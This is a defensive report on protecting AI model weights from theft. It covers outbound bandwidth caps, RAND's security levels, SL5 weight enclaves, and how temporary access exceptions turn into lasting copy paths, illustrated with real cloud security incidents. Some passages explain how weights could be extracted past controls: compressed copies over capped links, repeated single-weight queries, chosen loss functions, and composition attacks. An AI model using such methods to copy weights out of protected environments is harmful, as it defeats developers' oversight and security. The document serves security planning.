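# Exceptions to restricted access to AI model weights: how temporary grants become permanent copy paths, and how to prevent it

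## What a narrow-interface policy protects, and what an exception does to it

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Anyone with a full copy and suitable computers can run the model without its developer. Some developers therefore keep the weights of their most capable models inside a protected environment and let staff and software reach them only through a narrow interface, which restricts what it accepts and how much data it can send out. People who use the model this way have mediated access, meaning that a service runs the computation and returns an answer while the weights stay in the protected environment.

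Some work still requires the raw weight file. An engineer tracing a numerical fault, a team moving to a new data centre or a partner that must run the model on its own machines may have to read or move the weights in bulk, so the developer approves an exception to its policy. Exceptions are ordinary and often justified, but the storage, accounts and copies that people set up for them tend to outlast the need. Until they are removed, they can undo most of what the policy achieves.

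### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. One reason it gives for guarding the weights ahead of other parts of an AI system is that stealing them spares a thief the cost of training. A rival building an equivalent model needs the data, the algorithms and the computing power, and RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only machines to run them and the model's architecture (how the weights fit together), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

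Restricting access to weights is also more practical than restricting access to the architecture. Many engineers need to know the architecture and can memorise it, whereas nobody can memorise the weights, and most work with them does not require unrestricted read access.

Theft of weights is also permanent. The owner of a stolen password can change it, but a copied weight file keeps working as well as the original and can be copied again. Developers control how people use a model mostly through the service around it, where they can filter dangerous requests, keep logs, and suspend accounts. The copied file includes none of these controls. It does include any refusals the developer trained into the model, but whoever holds the weights can train them out. RAND counted at least one known case, arguably two, of one of the most capable models of its time leaking irreversibly, citing press reports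 about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

### Size as a defence

The weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes (TB, trillions of bytes), and RAND expected them to grow. The output users need is mostly text, which is tiny by comparison. A developer can therefore cap the rate at which data leaves the protected environment, so that text gets through but copying the weights takes much longer. Specialists call this egress limiting, or in plain terms, an outbound limit.

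*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an adversary cannot steal more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack. Most security measures work against particular attacks that someone has foreseen. A cap on outgoing data holds equally against a hacker exploiting an unknown software flaw and an employee with a valid badge, as long as neither can change the cap.

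The time needed to copy a model's weights out is the file size divided by the transfer rate. A 2 TB model takes 231 days at 100 kilobytes per second and 23 days at 1 megabyte per second. A 10 gigabit-per-second link, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, carries 1.25 gigabytes per second and moves the file in about 27 minutes.

| Outbound path | Full 2 TB file | If 200 GB would do |
|---|---|---|
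| 400 kB per hour (an example of RAND's) | about 570 years | about 57 years |
| 100 kB per second | 231 days | 23 days |
| 1 MB per second | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 10 Gbit per second, no cap | 27 minutes | under 3 minutes |

The right-hand column is included because a thief can take a smaller version of the file. Models often still perform decently when each weight is stored in only four bits, and in some designs a fraction of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. RAND advised defenders to treat the effective size as at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) gives further reason for a wide margin, since compression makes theft over a limited link more feasible.

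These copy times matter because they determine how long a security team has to notice a theft. Suppose the team is confident it can spot a steady leak within a week. Over a path capped at 100 kB per second, a thief could take about 60 GB in that week, which is 3 percent of the file as stored but 30 percent of it at RAND's discounted size. Over the uncapped link, the thief could copy the whole file in 27 minutes, possibly in the middle of the night.

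Now suppose the developer caps every ordinary path at 100 kB per second and opens one 10 Gbit/s route for a migration. While that route is open, a thief could copy the weights out in as little as 27 minutes. The caps on the other paths don't lengthen that time, because the thief can use the fastest one. The policy's protection therefore depends on the fastest path open at any moment, not on average bandwidth over the year or across the estate. Capped paths also add up, so ten of them at 100 kB per second allow 1 MB per second unless a single limit covers them all.

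### RAND's five levels, and what its experts could not agree on

RAND sorted defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers they would probably stop. SL1 holds off amateurs, and SL2 holds off professionals looking for easy targets. SL3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 adds the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, and SL5 adds the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level includes the measures of those below it. RAND intended the levels as benchmarks to calibrate against, not as a compliance standard.

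The narrow interface enters at SL3, where the developer has to start worrying about its own staff. At that level even authorised users have no direct read access to any copy of the weights. RAND described three ways to let them work anyway:

- They use services that the security team has certified as hard to abuse for extraction.
- They run whatever code they like on a server whose total output stays very low, for example under 1 percent of the weights' size per year.
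- They work freely in a sealed room, on a network with no outside connection, and no storage device goes in or out.

At SL4, hardware enforces the limit, which applies to all continuous connections combined and is roughly 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For the 2 TB model, that is 100 GB a year, or about 3 kB per second. A limit of 100 kB per second is lax by this standard, since it would let out more than 3 TB in a year, over one and a half times the model's size.

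RAND's own example shows how easily individual quotas can add up to more than a limit on total output. It suggested that each approved researcher might receive a quota of 1 GB of output a month, with a fixed cap on the number of accounts, for example 50. A single dishonest researcher would need 167 years to remove 2 TB, but fifty accounts together could send out 600 GB a year, thirty times the 1 percent figure. They could move a copy compressed to 200 GB in four months. It is far-fetched that an attacker would control all fifty accounts, but less so that one would compromise the system that issues the quotas.

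The experts disagreed about rate-limiting. Some told RAND that it was extremely useful and did little harm to legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and impossible to apply without severely harming that work. Part of the disagreement is about facts that differ between developers, chiefly how much data has to leave. Given the division above, it is harder to argue that a cap is ineffective if it really covers every path. The objection is stronger as a prediction that no organisation will keep every path under the cap for long.

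They also disagreed about how many people should be able to reach the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. The SL3 benchmark settled on 100 people with output-limited access, 50 with access to the sealed network and 20 who can make copies. RAND pointed out that better interfaces make this question much less contentious. That seems right, because it matters less who uses an interface that cannot output the weights file. Exceptions make the number matter more again, because an attacker can bribe, threaten or fool anyone who has raw access.

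RAND warns that even if a system's security is otherwise comprehensive, a thief can still take the weights if other, less secure copies exist. It lists several ways such copies arise, including backups, leftover files from training, and a copy that a researcher meant to be temporary.

### Weight enclaves: the draft for the highest level

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve Security Level 5 (SL5). The non-profit SL5 Task Force took a similar view of current best practice in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, and thought that, by default, AI would probably be automating AI research before anyone reached SL5. The group brings together engineers from AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists, and aims to let developers put SL5 in place within months of deciding to. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of the group's standard,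 *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, as a preliminary draft.

The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. Inside it are weight enclaves, more strictly isolated zones that contain the protected models and the systems that need direct access to the weights to train, run, adjust or dissect the models. Each enclave is in a single facility. Only software that has passed testing and is cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits the flow of data out, and this limit holds even if an attempted theft goes unnoticed.

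Thiergart and colleagues state that all this works only if the models are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where they are not, the developer needs other controls. For example, a public service that produced 100 billion tokens a day, at roughly four bytes each, would send out 400 GB daily and reach the size of the 2 TB model in five days. A cap loose enough for that traffic would not protect the weights for long. The draft largely avoids this problem by considering a laboratory that uses its best models internally to automate research. Even there, it recommends saving bandwidth, for instance by moving data-intensive systems into the enclave or removing a model's intermediate reasoning before the answer leaves.

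*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests another way to keep the condition true for models that serve outside users. Ordinary language compresses far better than weights do, so a defender who compresses outputs can tighten the limit without cutting users off. The paper also proposes a layered arrangement in which the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker model, within a strict bit limit, and the weaker model writes the full reply.

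The draft lists many open questions, from the vetting of staff to the supply of suitable chips, and two of them bear directly on the outbound limit. Thiergart and colleagues have not fixed the bandwidth threshold, which they list among their unresolved questions and want each organisation to set by model size and threat. They are also unsure how training spread over several sites could work under these rules. The work has gone beyond paper, however: according to a staff profile, MATS's *Guy*, the team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI developers. (MATS is a training programme for AI safety researchers.)

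Even this design leaves a way to copy data in bulk. Enclaves may not connect to each other directly over a network, but transfers above the outbound limit can travel on encrypted physical media, and two terabytes fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. The hardware cap does make exceptions harder to hide, because someone has to lay a cable or carry a drive through a guarded door, where other people can see it happen. A software limit can be lifted by editing one line of configuration, and that edit may be invisible a month later.

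### What developers have published

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the third of its own safety levels, a scale separate from RAND's. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes security measures against non-state attackers, including outbound bandwidth controls, control over which software runs on staff machines, and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights.

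The accompanying announcement, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, gives the same reasoning as RAND. Because the weights are large, limiting outbound traffic makes them slower to steal, and security systems can detect unusual bandwidth use and block it. Anthropic called the controls preliminary but expected the limits eventually to be low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise deeply compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. This implies that the limits were not yet that low in May 2025. The announcement gives no figure from which an outsider could calculate a transfer time.

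To impose a limit, the company first had to find out which data was leaving its systems and why. It reported that this knowledge also improved its detection of attacks, a benefit the theory does not predict. In the experts' dispute, the company's experience is some evidence that a developer with a large public service can operate under an outbound limit of some kind, but it doesn't show whether such a developer could manage with a tight one.

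In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which model developers can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the duties are law, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began in August 2026. The Code's safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models. If the weights of such a model are not public, signatories commit, among other things, to keep a registry of where the weights are and to audit, at least every six months, who and what may access them.

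### The four things an exception creates

An exception is an approved departure from the narrow-interface policy that lets a person or a program read or move weights in bulk. It differs from a breach because it is approved, and from everyday use of the model, however heavy, because it gives bulk access to the weights. The holder receives a grant, which should name the holder, a scope and an end date.

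Developers cannot simply refuse all exceptions. RAND noted that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings, need full access to the weights, so they fit none of its three permitted arrangements. A developer that adopts the policy before rebuilding those tools will receive requests for exceptions from the first week.

For example, a model might begin to give garbled answers after a move to new chips, and the tools that could locate the fault might need the whole weight file on a test cluster outside the protected environment. The security team approves two weeks of access. People then make four separate changes to provide it.

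They add a permission, an entry in the access-control system that lets a service account (an account for a program, not a person) read the weights. They issue a credential, a secret the program uses to prove that it is that service account. If they are in a hurry, they may instead issue a bearer token, a string or link that works for anyone who has it. They open a network route from the protected environment to the test cluster that bypasses the outbound limit, because at 100 kB per second the transfer would take most of a year. The transfer leaves a 2 TB copy of the weights on the test cluster's own storage.

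The four are worth distinguishing because each damages the policy differently. A permission alone leaves the outbound limit in force, so an attacker who takes over the service account can read everything but needs 231 days to transfer it out. A route alone lets data out quickly but gives no access to the weights. A permission and a route together cut the transfer time to 27 minutes. A credential makes the permission portable, so it can end up in a script, a chat message or a laptop backup.

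The copy is the worst of the four because it doesn't depend on the other three. Once it is on the test cluster, the time needed to steal it depends on that cluster's links and guards, and the limit around the original no longer protects it.

In most organisations, the permission is held in identity management, the credential in a secrets store, the route in the network systems and the copy in storage, with a different team running each. Ending one does not end the others. An engineer who deletes the copy on the last day of the fortnight leaves the permission, credential and route in place, and an administrator who revokes the permission leaves the copy.

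Leftover access from unrelated projects can also combine. A route left from a March migration and a permission left from a June debugging session may together form an uncapped path out of the protected environment. Nobody would have requested that path, and no approver would have seen it.

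## Tracing how a temporary grant becomes a permanent copy path

A leftover path often begins with a sensible but hurried decision. With a deadline close, an approver grants more access than the task needs. An engineer copies the weights somewhere convenient, and another team's job starts to read the copy. The engineer who asked for the exception leaves. When the end date arrives, someone extends the grant because nobody who remains can say what would stop working without it. By then the grant has become a standing path, a way to copy weights in bulk that stays usable although nobody is actively justifying it.

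No AI developer has published the history of such an exception for its own weights. Companies and investigators have documented most of these steps in ordinary cloud systems, where intruders or outsiders reached email, source code, passwords and workstation backups. Those incidents are good evidence of how busy organisations treat temporary access, but weaker evidence of how often the same thing happens at a developer with a strict policy for weights, where approvers have more reason to be careful.

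### An urgent fault in a running model

In the earlier example, a model began to give garbled answers after a move to new chips. Users are complaining, and the engineer on call does not know which of several stored versions contains the fault, so she asks for read access to the whole weights store. The approver cannot tell which files matter either, and grants the access for two weeks.

Developers often grant unnecessary permissions even when there is no emergency. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examined 789 open-source applications built on Amazon's Lambda service, which runs small programs on demand. It used a tool that analyzed each application's code and compared the permissions it needed with those the developer had granted. It found that 47.7 percent of the applications had permissions they did not need, and that the average application held about 419 permissions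 when fewer than two would have been enough. Wildcards, which grant every action of some kind at once, raise that average. A single wildcard on Amazon's storage service covers 106 actions. The sample consisted of public projects, which may be sloppier than a company's internal systems, and the study measured how broad the grants were, not how long they lasted.

A grant can also widen after someone has approved it if it uses a cloud provider's ready-made set of permissions, because the provider can change what is in the set. In December 2021, as Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount, Amazon accidentally added the right to read stored files to a set meant to let its support service see only descriptions of those files. Customers who relied on that set had not approved the change.

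The engineer needs her credential on several machines, so she pastes it into the incident chat. The Hacker News (2026) lists incident response and troubleshooting among the occasions when teams share credentials this way. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), by GitGuardian, a company that scans for exposed passwords and keys, traced about 28 percent of leaks to chat and other collaboration tools. Only 4 percent of secrets appeared both there and in code, so a security team that searches only its code for leaked credentials will probably miss hers.

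Debugging can also create copies of the weights that are easy to overlook. When a program crashes, the system can save its memory to a file, called a crash dump, for engineers to study. A program that serves a model has the weights in memory, so its crash dump can include them. A policy that covers only the weight files leaves these copies unrestricted.

Microsoft had a similar gap in its control of signing keys, which are nearly as valuable as model weights. Its login service uses these keys to sign the tokens that prove who a user is, so anyone with a key can forge tokens. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, traces one key that Microsoft issued in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft intended to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed this when work to strengthen the consumer system ran into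 unforeseen difficulties. Staff replaced the keys in that system by hand, and not often. In 2021 the manual process caused a major cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped replacing the keys altogether. It had already automated key replacement for business customers and planned to do the same for consumers, but had not yet done so. It also had no alert to notify its teams of the age of the keys in use.

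In May 2023 a hacking group with ties to China used the old key to forge tokens. It was a consumer key, but a separate flaw let the forged tokens open business mailboxes too. The group got into the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft learned of the intrusion from the State Department, which had detected it. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June 2023, about 27 months after its planned retirement date. The Cyber Safety Review Board blamed the key's survival on the halt to manual replacement, the unfinished automation and the missing alerts.

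Microsoft understandably stopped replacing keys after doing so caused an outage that customers noticed. Leaving an old key in place then had no visible effect for two years.

Nobody has established how the group got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that staff had probably moved a crash dump containing the key from the secure environment to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network, where the group had taken over an engineer's account. Microsoft later found no dump that contained the key, and corrected its announcement in March 2024. However, it confirmed that its standard debugging process had not previously prohibited taking dumps out of the secure environment.

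At the AI developer, the engineer finds the fault in four days. Her colleagues like the script she wrote to compare the model's answers on old and new chips, so they make it a nightly test of every new version, run under the same service account. Nobody files a new request, since the existing grant covers it. In the spring she takes a job elsewhere.

People often keep their access after they leave, even though the personnel department tells IT that they have gone. In a survey of 1,000 chief information and security officers by the software company CloudEagle, which TechRadar reported, 48 percent admitted that former staff still had access, in some cases months after leaving. A service account has no leaving date to prompt IT to remove its access.

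A series of extensions has turned the two weeks into four months. The copy on the test cluster has probably been deleted because other people wanted the disk space, but the permission and the credential remain. During a product launch week, the next approver can either extend the access with one click or spend a morning working out whether anything still needs the account. The serving team gets credit for keeping the model running and catching faults early, so a member who closes the account will be blamed if the nightly test stops and won't be thanked for preventing a theft.

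### A move between clouds

Suppose the developer's contract with a cloud provider ends in June and the developer has to move to another provider. The migration team gets an exception that gives it a fast route between the two providers and permission to read everything in the weights store. Copying a store with 500 saved versions of a 2 TB model takes more than nine days at 10 Gbit/s, and the team has to check that each version arrived intact, so the route legitimately stays open for weeks.

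When the new site works, the team keeps some old copies in case it has to switch back. An evaluation job that nobody listed still reads from the old site. Then the team breaks up, and the recorded owner of the exception is a project that has finished. The route stays open, and the copies at the old provider remain under whatever rules applied there when the site was set up.

Old environments tend to keep old rules, which also caused a breach at Microsoft. Microsoft (2024) described how a group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service got into its corporate email. The group tried a few common passwords against a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid notice, and got into an account in an old test environment that did not require a second proof of identity. The group then took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's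 corporate systems, created more applications, and used the old one to grant them access to mailboxes.

The attack on the mailboxes ran from November 2023 to January 2024, according to Wiz's *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment* (2024), and Microsoft detected it on 12 January. Microsoft disclosed in March that the group had also reached some source code and internal systems. It has not explained why a test application had such access. It said that if the same team set up the test environment today, company policy would require the second proof of identity. Microsoft had evidently not applied that policy to the existing environment.

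The intruders' new applications were also useful because an application with its own permission keeps working after an administrator closes the account used to create it. For the same reason, an AI developer that closes the migration team's accounts can leave in place whatever those accounts set up.

To close a migration properly, staff must remove a long list of things, and they can miss a few. In October 2023 an intruder broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other firms, and obtained thousands of credentials belonging to Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network. Cloudflare meant to replace them all. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas admitted in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that it missed one access token and three service accounts because staff wrongly believed they were unused.

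One of the service accounts had administrator rights over Cloudflare's ticketing system, and another could access the company's source code. An attacker, probably working for a state, started trying the credentials on 14 November. Within days the attacker was reading internal tickets, including some about Cloudflare's response to the Okta break-in, and had created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's to keep access if Cloudflare disabled the service account. The attacker later gathered 76 code repositories on the ticketing server. Cloudflare could not confirm that the attacker had copied them out of its network but treated them as stolen. On 23 November the attacker added the service account to an administrator group. An automatic alert went off two minutes later, and Cloudflare had shut the attacker out by the next day.

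Although the attacker never reached customer data or the global network, Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems, and wiped and restarted every machine in its global network. The attacker had also failed to get into a new data centre in Brazil, but Cloudflare still sent the equipment there back to the manufacturers for inspection and then replaced it. The cleanup was the company's highest priority for over a month.

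Cloudflare left the four credentials in place because it believed they were unused. That belief was a good reason to revoke them at once, since revoking idle credentials would have broken nothing. TechTarget asked the company why it had thought they were unused and had received no answer by publication.

It can be hard to tell whether anything still uses a credential. Cloudflare reported that, on another occasion, it tried to show administrators when each customer's service tokens had last worked so that they could safely delete idle ones. The change accidentally overwrote other information about the tokens and disabled live ones, which degraded many of the company's products. An engineer who remembers an incident like that will hesitate to delete old credentials.

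The migration team also has little reason to finish, because its milestone was the launch of the new site, which it has met. Cost prompts only a partial cleanup. At a typical list price of two cents per gigabyte, 500 versions of 2 TB each cost about $20,000 a month, and someone in finance will eventually ask about that. The team then deletes 499 versions and keeps one for switching back. That version is enough for a thief, and it costs only $40 a month, which nobody will question.

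### A conversion job with an extra reader

A conversion job rewrites a model's weights in another form, such as a four-bit version that fits on cheaper machines. Suppose the developer approves thirty days of raw access for a conversion job. The job reads the full weights and writes its results to a bucket, a named container for files in a cloud storage service. To avoid handling access requests during testing, the conversion team lets the entire engineering group read the bucket. An evaluation team finds the converted files convenient and sets up its own tests to use them. The approver doesn't know this, and quite possibly the conversion team doesn't either.

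When the access expires on the thirtieth day, the evaluation team's tests fail. The team complains, and whoever restores the access sets a distant expiry date to avoid a repeat.

Something very similar happened to Microsoft's own AI researchers, in public. They had published image-recognition models on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with instructions to download the files from a link. The link contained a shared access signature, or SAS token, which is a bearer token for Microsoft's Azure storage service. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by the security company that discovered the problem, gives these dates:

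- On 20 July 2020 the link with the token first appeared on GitHub. The token was due to expire on 5 October 2021.
- On 6 October 2021, the day after it expired, someone changed the expiry date to 6 October 2051.
- On 22 June 2023 Wiz, which was scanning the internet for badly configured storage, found the link and reported it.
- On 24 June 2023 Microsoft invalidated the token.
- On 7 July 2023 Microsoft replaced it on GitHub.
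- On 18 September 2023 the case became public.

The token expired on schedule in October 2021, and without a renewal the exposure would have lasted under fifteen months. Instead, someone renewed it until 2051, and the exposure lasted thirty-five months. Neither company has said who chose that date or why, but someone probably noticed the downloads failing and wanted to avoid another expiry. Azure allowed the date because this type of token has no upper limit on its lifetime.

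The link also gave full control of the entire storage account, not just the models, so a visitor could change and delete files as well as read them. Besides the public models, the account contained 38 TB of private data, nineteen times the size of a 2 TB model. This data included backups of two workstations, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 Microsoft employees. The backups were still in storage even though, according to Microsoft (2023), the workstations had belonged to people who had since left the company. Microsoft also said that the link exposed no customer data.

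An administrator looking at the account would have seen nothing wrong, because Azure displayed it as private and does not record tokens of this kind, which users create on their own machines. Microsoft also had a system that repeatedly searches its public code for exposed secrets. The system had found this link, but Microsoft wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm.

Wiz explains that an administrator can cancel such a token only by replacing the key that signed it, which also cancels every other token signed with that key. Microsoft did this within two days of the report. Judging by the dates, the public download link then seems to have been down for thirteen days. This was a small loss compared with the exposure of 38 TB of private files, but the researchers' users would have noticed it at once, while nobody had noticed the exposure for nearly three years.

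The token combined two of the four things an exception creates, the permission and the credential, in one line of text. The storage service accepted connections from the internet, so there was a route, and the private files were already in the account. In the developer's conversion bucket, the copy survives, along with the evaluation team's permission to read it. The job runs whenever the developer trains a new version, so the bucket always contains the latest model, in a smaller form that is easier to steal. If the original uses 16 bits for each weight, the four-bit version of a 2 TB model takes up about 500 GB.

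The evaluation team likes the bucket because it saves them work. The conversion team has finished its project and wouldn't benefit from spending weeks building the evaluators a narrower service. The security team would like to delete the bucket, but its records list one approved reader, and deleting the bucket would break another team's job.

### When waivers become routine

Sociologists have seen the same pattern in organisations much stricter than a software company. Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, called it the normalisation of deviance. A group departs from its own standard, nothing bad happens, and it concludes that the departure was safe. Seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights. In 1985 NASA made the damage a formal bar to launching, but the manager responsible waived it for flight after flight until the seals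 failed. The presidential commission that investigated found no system that required every level of management to consider such waivers. The Cyber Safety Review Board reached a related verdict on Microsoft. Bill Gates had told all staff in 2002 to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features, and the board concluded that the company had "drifted away from this ethos". Accident studies explain how a rule can lose its force, but because they start from disasters, they cannot show how likely any particular rule is to do so. Leftover access may be the harder case, since NASA's engineers could inspect damaged seals after each flight, while an open route that no thief has used yet looks the same as a safe one.

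### How much leftover access there is

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) draws on September 2026 data from thousands of organisations that use the company's monitoring products. It tracks the age of access keys, which keep working until somebody revokes them. Among Amazon cloud users with an active key, the share whose key was more than three years old rose from 20 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2026. Three years is longer than almost any debugging session or migration. The share rose from about 17 to 29 percent for Google Cloud service accounts, but fell from a peak of about 17 percent in 2024 to about 13 percent for Microsoft's cloud.

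Part of the rise may be a side effect of better practice, although that would not make the old keys any safer. More organisations now use logins that expire automatically, so they may be creating fewer new keys, which would make old keys a larger share of the total.

An old key may still be in daily use, but the 2024 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* suggests that many are not. In Amazon's cloud, 60 percent of users had an active key more than a year old, and over half of those users had credentials that had gone unused for more than 90 days. Datadog (2025) reported that the share of users with a key that old was 59 percent in Amazon's cloud a year later, compared with 55 percent in Google Cloud and 40 percent in Microsoft's cloud.

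The security company Sonrai counted idle accounts at 25 large enterprises, SC Media reported. According to Security Boulevard's *Analysis Uncovers Raft of Identity Issues in the Cloud* (2024), the average enterprise had 11,290 identities, meaning accounts for people or programs, and 61 percent were unused. Programs accounted for 88 percent of the unused identities, or roughly 6,000 per enterprise. Among identities with sensitive permissions, 92 percent had been inactive for more than 90 days. The sample is small, but even a much lower proportion would be worrying.

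People hold unused access on a similar scale. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) analysed 3.6 billion permissions in workplace applications belonging to 2.4 million workers and found that the workers used 4 percent of them in 90 days. The figure is relevant to how generously organisations grant access, but has little to do with cloud storage.

Even publicly leaked credentials, which have the strongest case for revocation, often keep working for years. In 2022, GitGuardian found working credentials in public code. It retested them four years later, and 64 percent still worked. For credentials from 2025, the figure was 77 percent. The batches differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most owners who don't revoke a leaked credential fairly soon never do. GitGuardian's explanation is that teams cannot replace credentials without risking an outage. Some owners probably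 never learned of the leak, and some of the projects may not matter to anyone.

Idle access is also among the reported causes of real breaches. In the Cloud Security Alliance's 2025 survey, 27 percent of organisations that had suffered a cloud breach cited weak identity hygiene. That category includes unreplaced keys, unused credentials and accounts without an owner, but also missing multi-factor authentication, so the share due to leftover access alone must be lower. According to Datadog, attackers now use AI agents that look for long-lived credentials first, so the danger may be growing.

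Datadog, Sonrai, Oso and GitGuardian all sell products for the problems they measured, which is a reason to distrust their exact figures more than the direction, on which they agree. None of them counted permissions to read model weights. A developer may guard its weights store far better than the rest of its systems, but the service accounts, keys and buckets around the store are the same kinds these companies measured.

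### Whether anyone has lost weights this way

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case in which someone took a developer's weights through a leftover internal exception. The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted started with copies the developers had given to outsiders. Microsoft's storage account did contain AI models, but the researchers had meant to give those away. The danger, as Wiz pointed out, was that an attacker with the link could have hidden malicious code in the model files and infected the machines of anyone who downloaded them. Prince and colleagues listed AI models among the things Cloudflare's intruder did not reach.

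This is not very reassuring. Microsoft lacked the logs to establish how or when hackers stole its signing key. It learned of the theft only because they used the key against the State Department, a customer that had paid extra for more detailed logs and was monitoring them. A thief with a copy of the weights does not need to return to the developer's systems. A developer that discovered the theft would also have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

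If someone is monitoring the route, a 2 TB transfer of weights is much harder to miss than a signing key, which can be sent in a single message. But an exception that opens a route around the outbound limit may also bypass the monitoring.

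## Deciding a request for raw access

In the earlier example, the engineer on call asked for read access to the whole weights store because she did not know which version contained the fault. It is more useful for an approver to ask what she needs to learn or produce than to ask only whether she is trustworthy and whether the matter is urgent, since the answer to both of those questions is yes. She needs to learn why a model that worked on the old chips gives garbled answers on the new ones, and she may be able to find out without reading the weights.

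The same question helps with requests to produce something. If a conversion team needs a four-bit version of the model, a program can read the weights and write that version inside the protected environment without anyone on the team seeing either file. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model with further examples, can also be done without raw access. RAND describes a fine-tuning service with two functions. One runs an input through the model and returns the final layer's output, and the other takes the error signal for that layer and passes it back through the model. A migration is different because the team's task is to move the whole file.

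### A night-time fault, from least to most exposure

Suppose the complaints start at 2 a.m. No developer has published how long the following steps take, so the times are assumptions. If the old chips are still running the model, the quickest fix is to send users back to them, which might take 15 minutes. The engineer then has until morning to find the fault. If the old chips are gone, users have to wait while she looks for it.

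She asks the service that holds the weights for a summary statistic of each file, a checksum, which changes if any part of the file does. If the 2 TB model consists of 400 files, the checksums total about 13 kB. Ten minutes later she knows that the files on the new chips match the originals, so the move did not damage them.

Even a service this narrow can leak the weights if it is poorly designed. RAND warns that an engineer can rerun code that returns a single weight until it has returned all of them. An engineer who can choose any loss function (the formula that scores a model's output during training) can also extract the weights from the scores. A checksum of a single 16-bit weight is no safer, because an engineer can try all 65,536 possible values. The service should therefore offer a fixed set of statistics over large blocks of weights, and users should not be able to choose the blocks.

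**A reviewed job inside the protected environment.** Next she writes a short script that runs inside the protected environment. It gives the same twenty questions to the model on an old chip and on a new one, then reports the first layer where the results differ and the size of the difference. Before it runs, a colleague reads the script to check that it returns only those two numbers, because someone with enough of a layer's full inputs and results could work out its weights. The review and the run take about an hour. The results differ from layer 60 of 100 onwards.

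A reviewer who reads scripts one at a time can miss a theft spread over many. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack, in which someone gets data out by combining individually authorised operations, and they note that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent it. The outbound limit therefore still has to apply to reviewed jobs.

**A stand-in model.** She now wants to pause the calculation at layer 60 and try changes, so she builds a model of the same shape, with random numbers in place of the weights, on an ordinary test cluster where she can use any tool. The stand-in works, which rules out a software fault caused by the size of the matrices, so the fault must depend on the values of the weights. She asks the service for the largest value in each layer, and layer 60's is far larger than the others. When she puts a few numbers of that size into the stand-in, it fails in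 the same way. The new chips use a number format with a smaller range, and the results at layer 60 exceed it. She has found this by about half past five, after seeing a hundred numbers out of roughly a trillion.

If random numbers had not been realistic enough, she could have used the weights of a public model with a similar design. A stand-in contains none of the developer's weights, but it takes longer to set up than a reviewed job and puts the model's architecture on a less protected cluster. If she forgets to delete it, a thief who finds it learns only the architecture, which many engineers already know.

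**A partial read.** If the stand-in had not reproduced the fault, she could have asked for the one matrix where the results first differ. At 100 kB per second, a 200 MB matrix takes 33 minutes to leave the protected environment. All of layer 60, about 20 GB, would take more than two days, so she would have to study it inside. That layer is 1 percent of the model, and RAND doubted that such a small share would be much use to a thief, though it warned that this could change. Unless the log records which parts each person and team have already read, a hundred requests for different layers will add up to the whole model.

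Some faults appear only when the whole model runs under a debugger. The engineer then needs a full copy inside the protected environment, on a machine with no outside connection. Copying takes 27 minutes at 10 Gbit/s, but approval takes longer. From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, approve each full copy and fix the number of copies in advance. A request made at 3 a.m. would probably have to wait until morning.

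| Access | What the engineer receives | Time if the tools exist | Time if staff must build them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistic | 13 kB of checksums | 10 minutes | 1 to 2 days |
| Reviewed job | A layer number and a few measurements | 1 hour | 1 day |
| Stand-in model | A model with no real weights | 2 hours | 2 to 3 days |
| Partial read | One 200 MB matrix | 1 to 2 hours | 1 day |
| Full copy inside | The whole model, on a sealed machine | Half a day | Several weeks |

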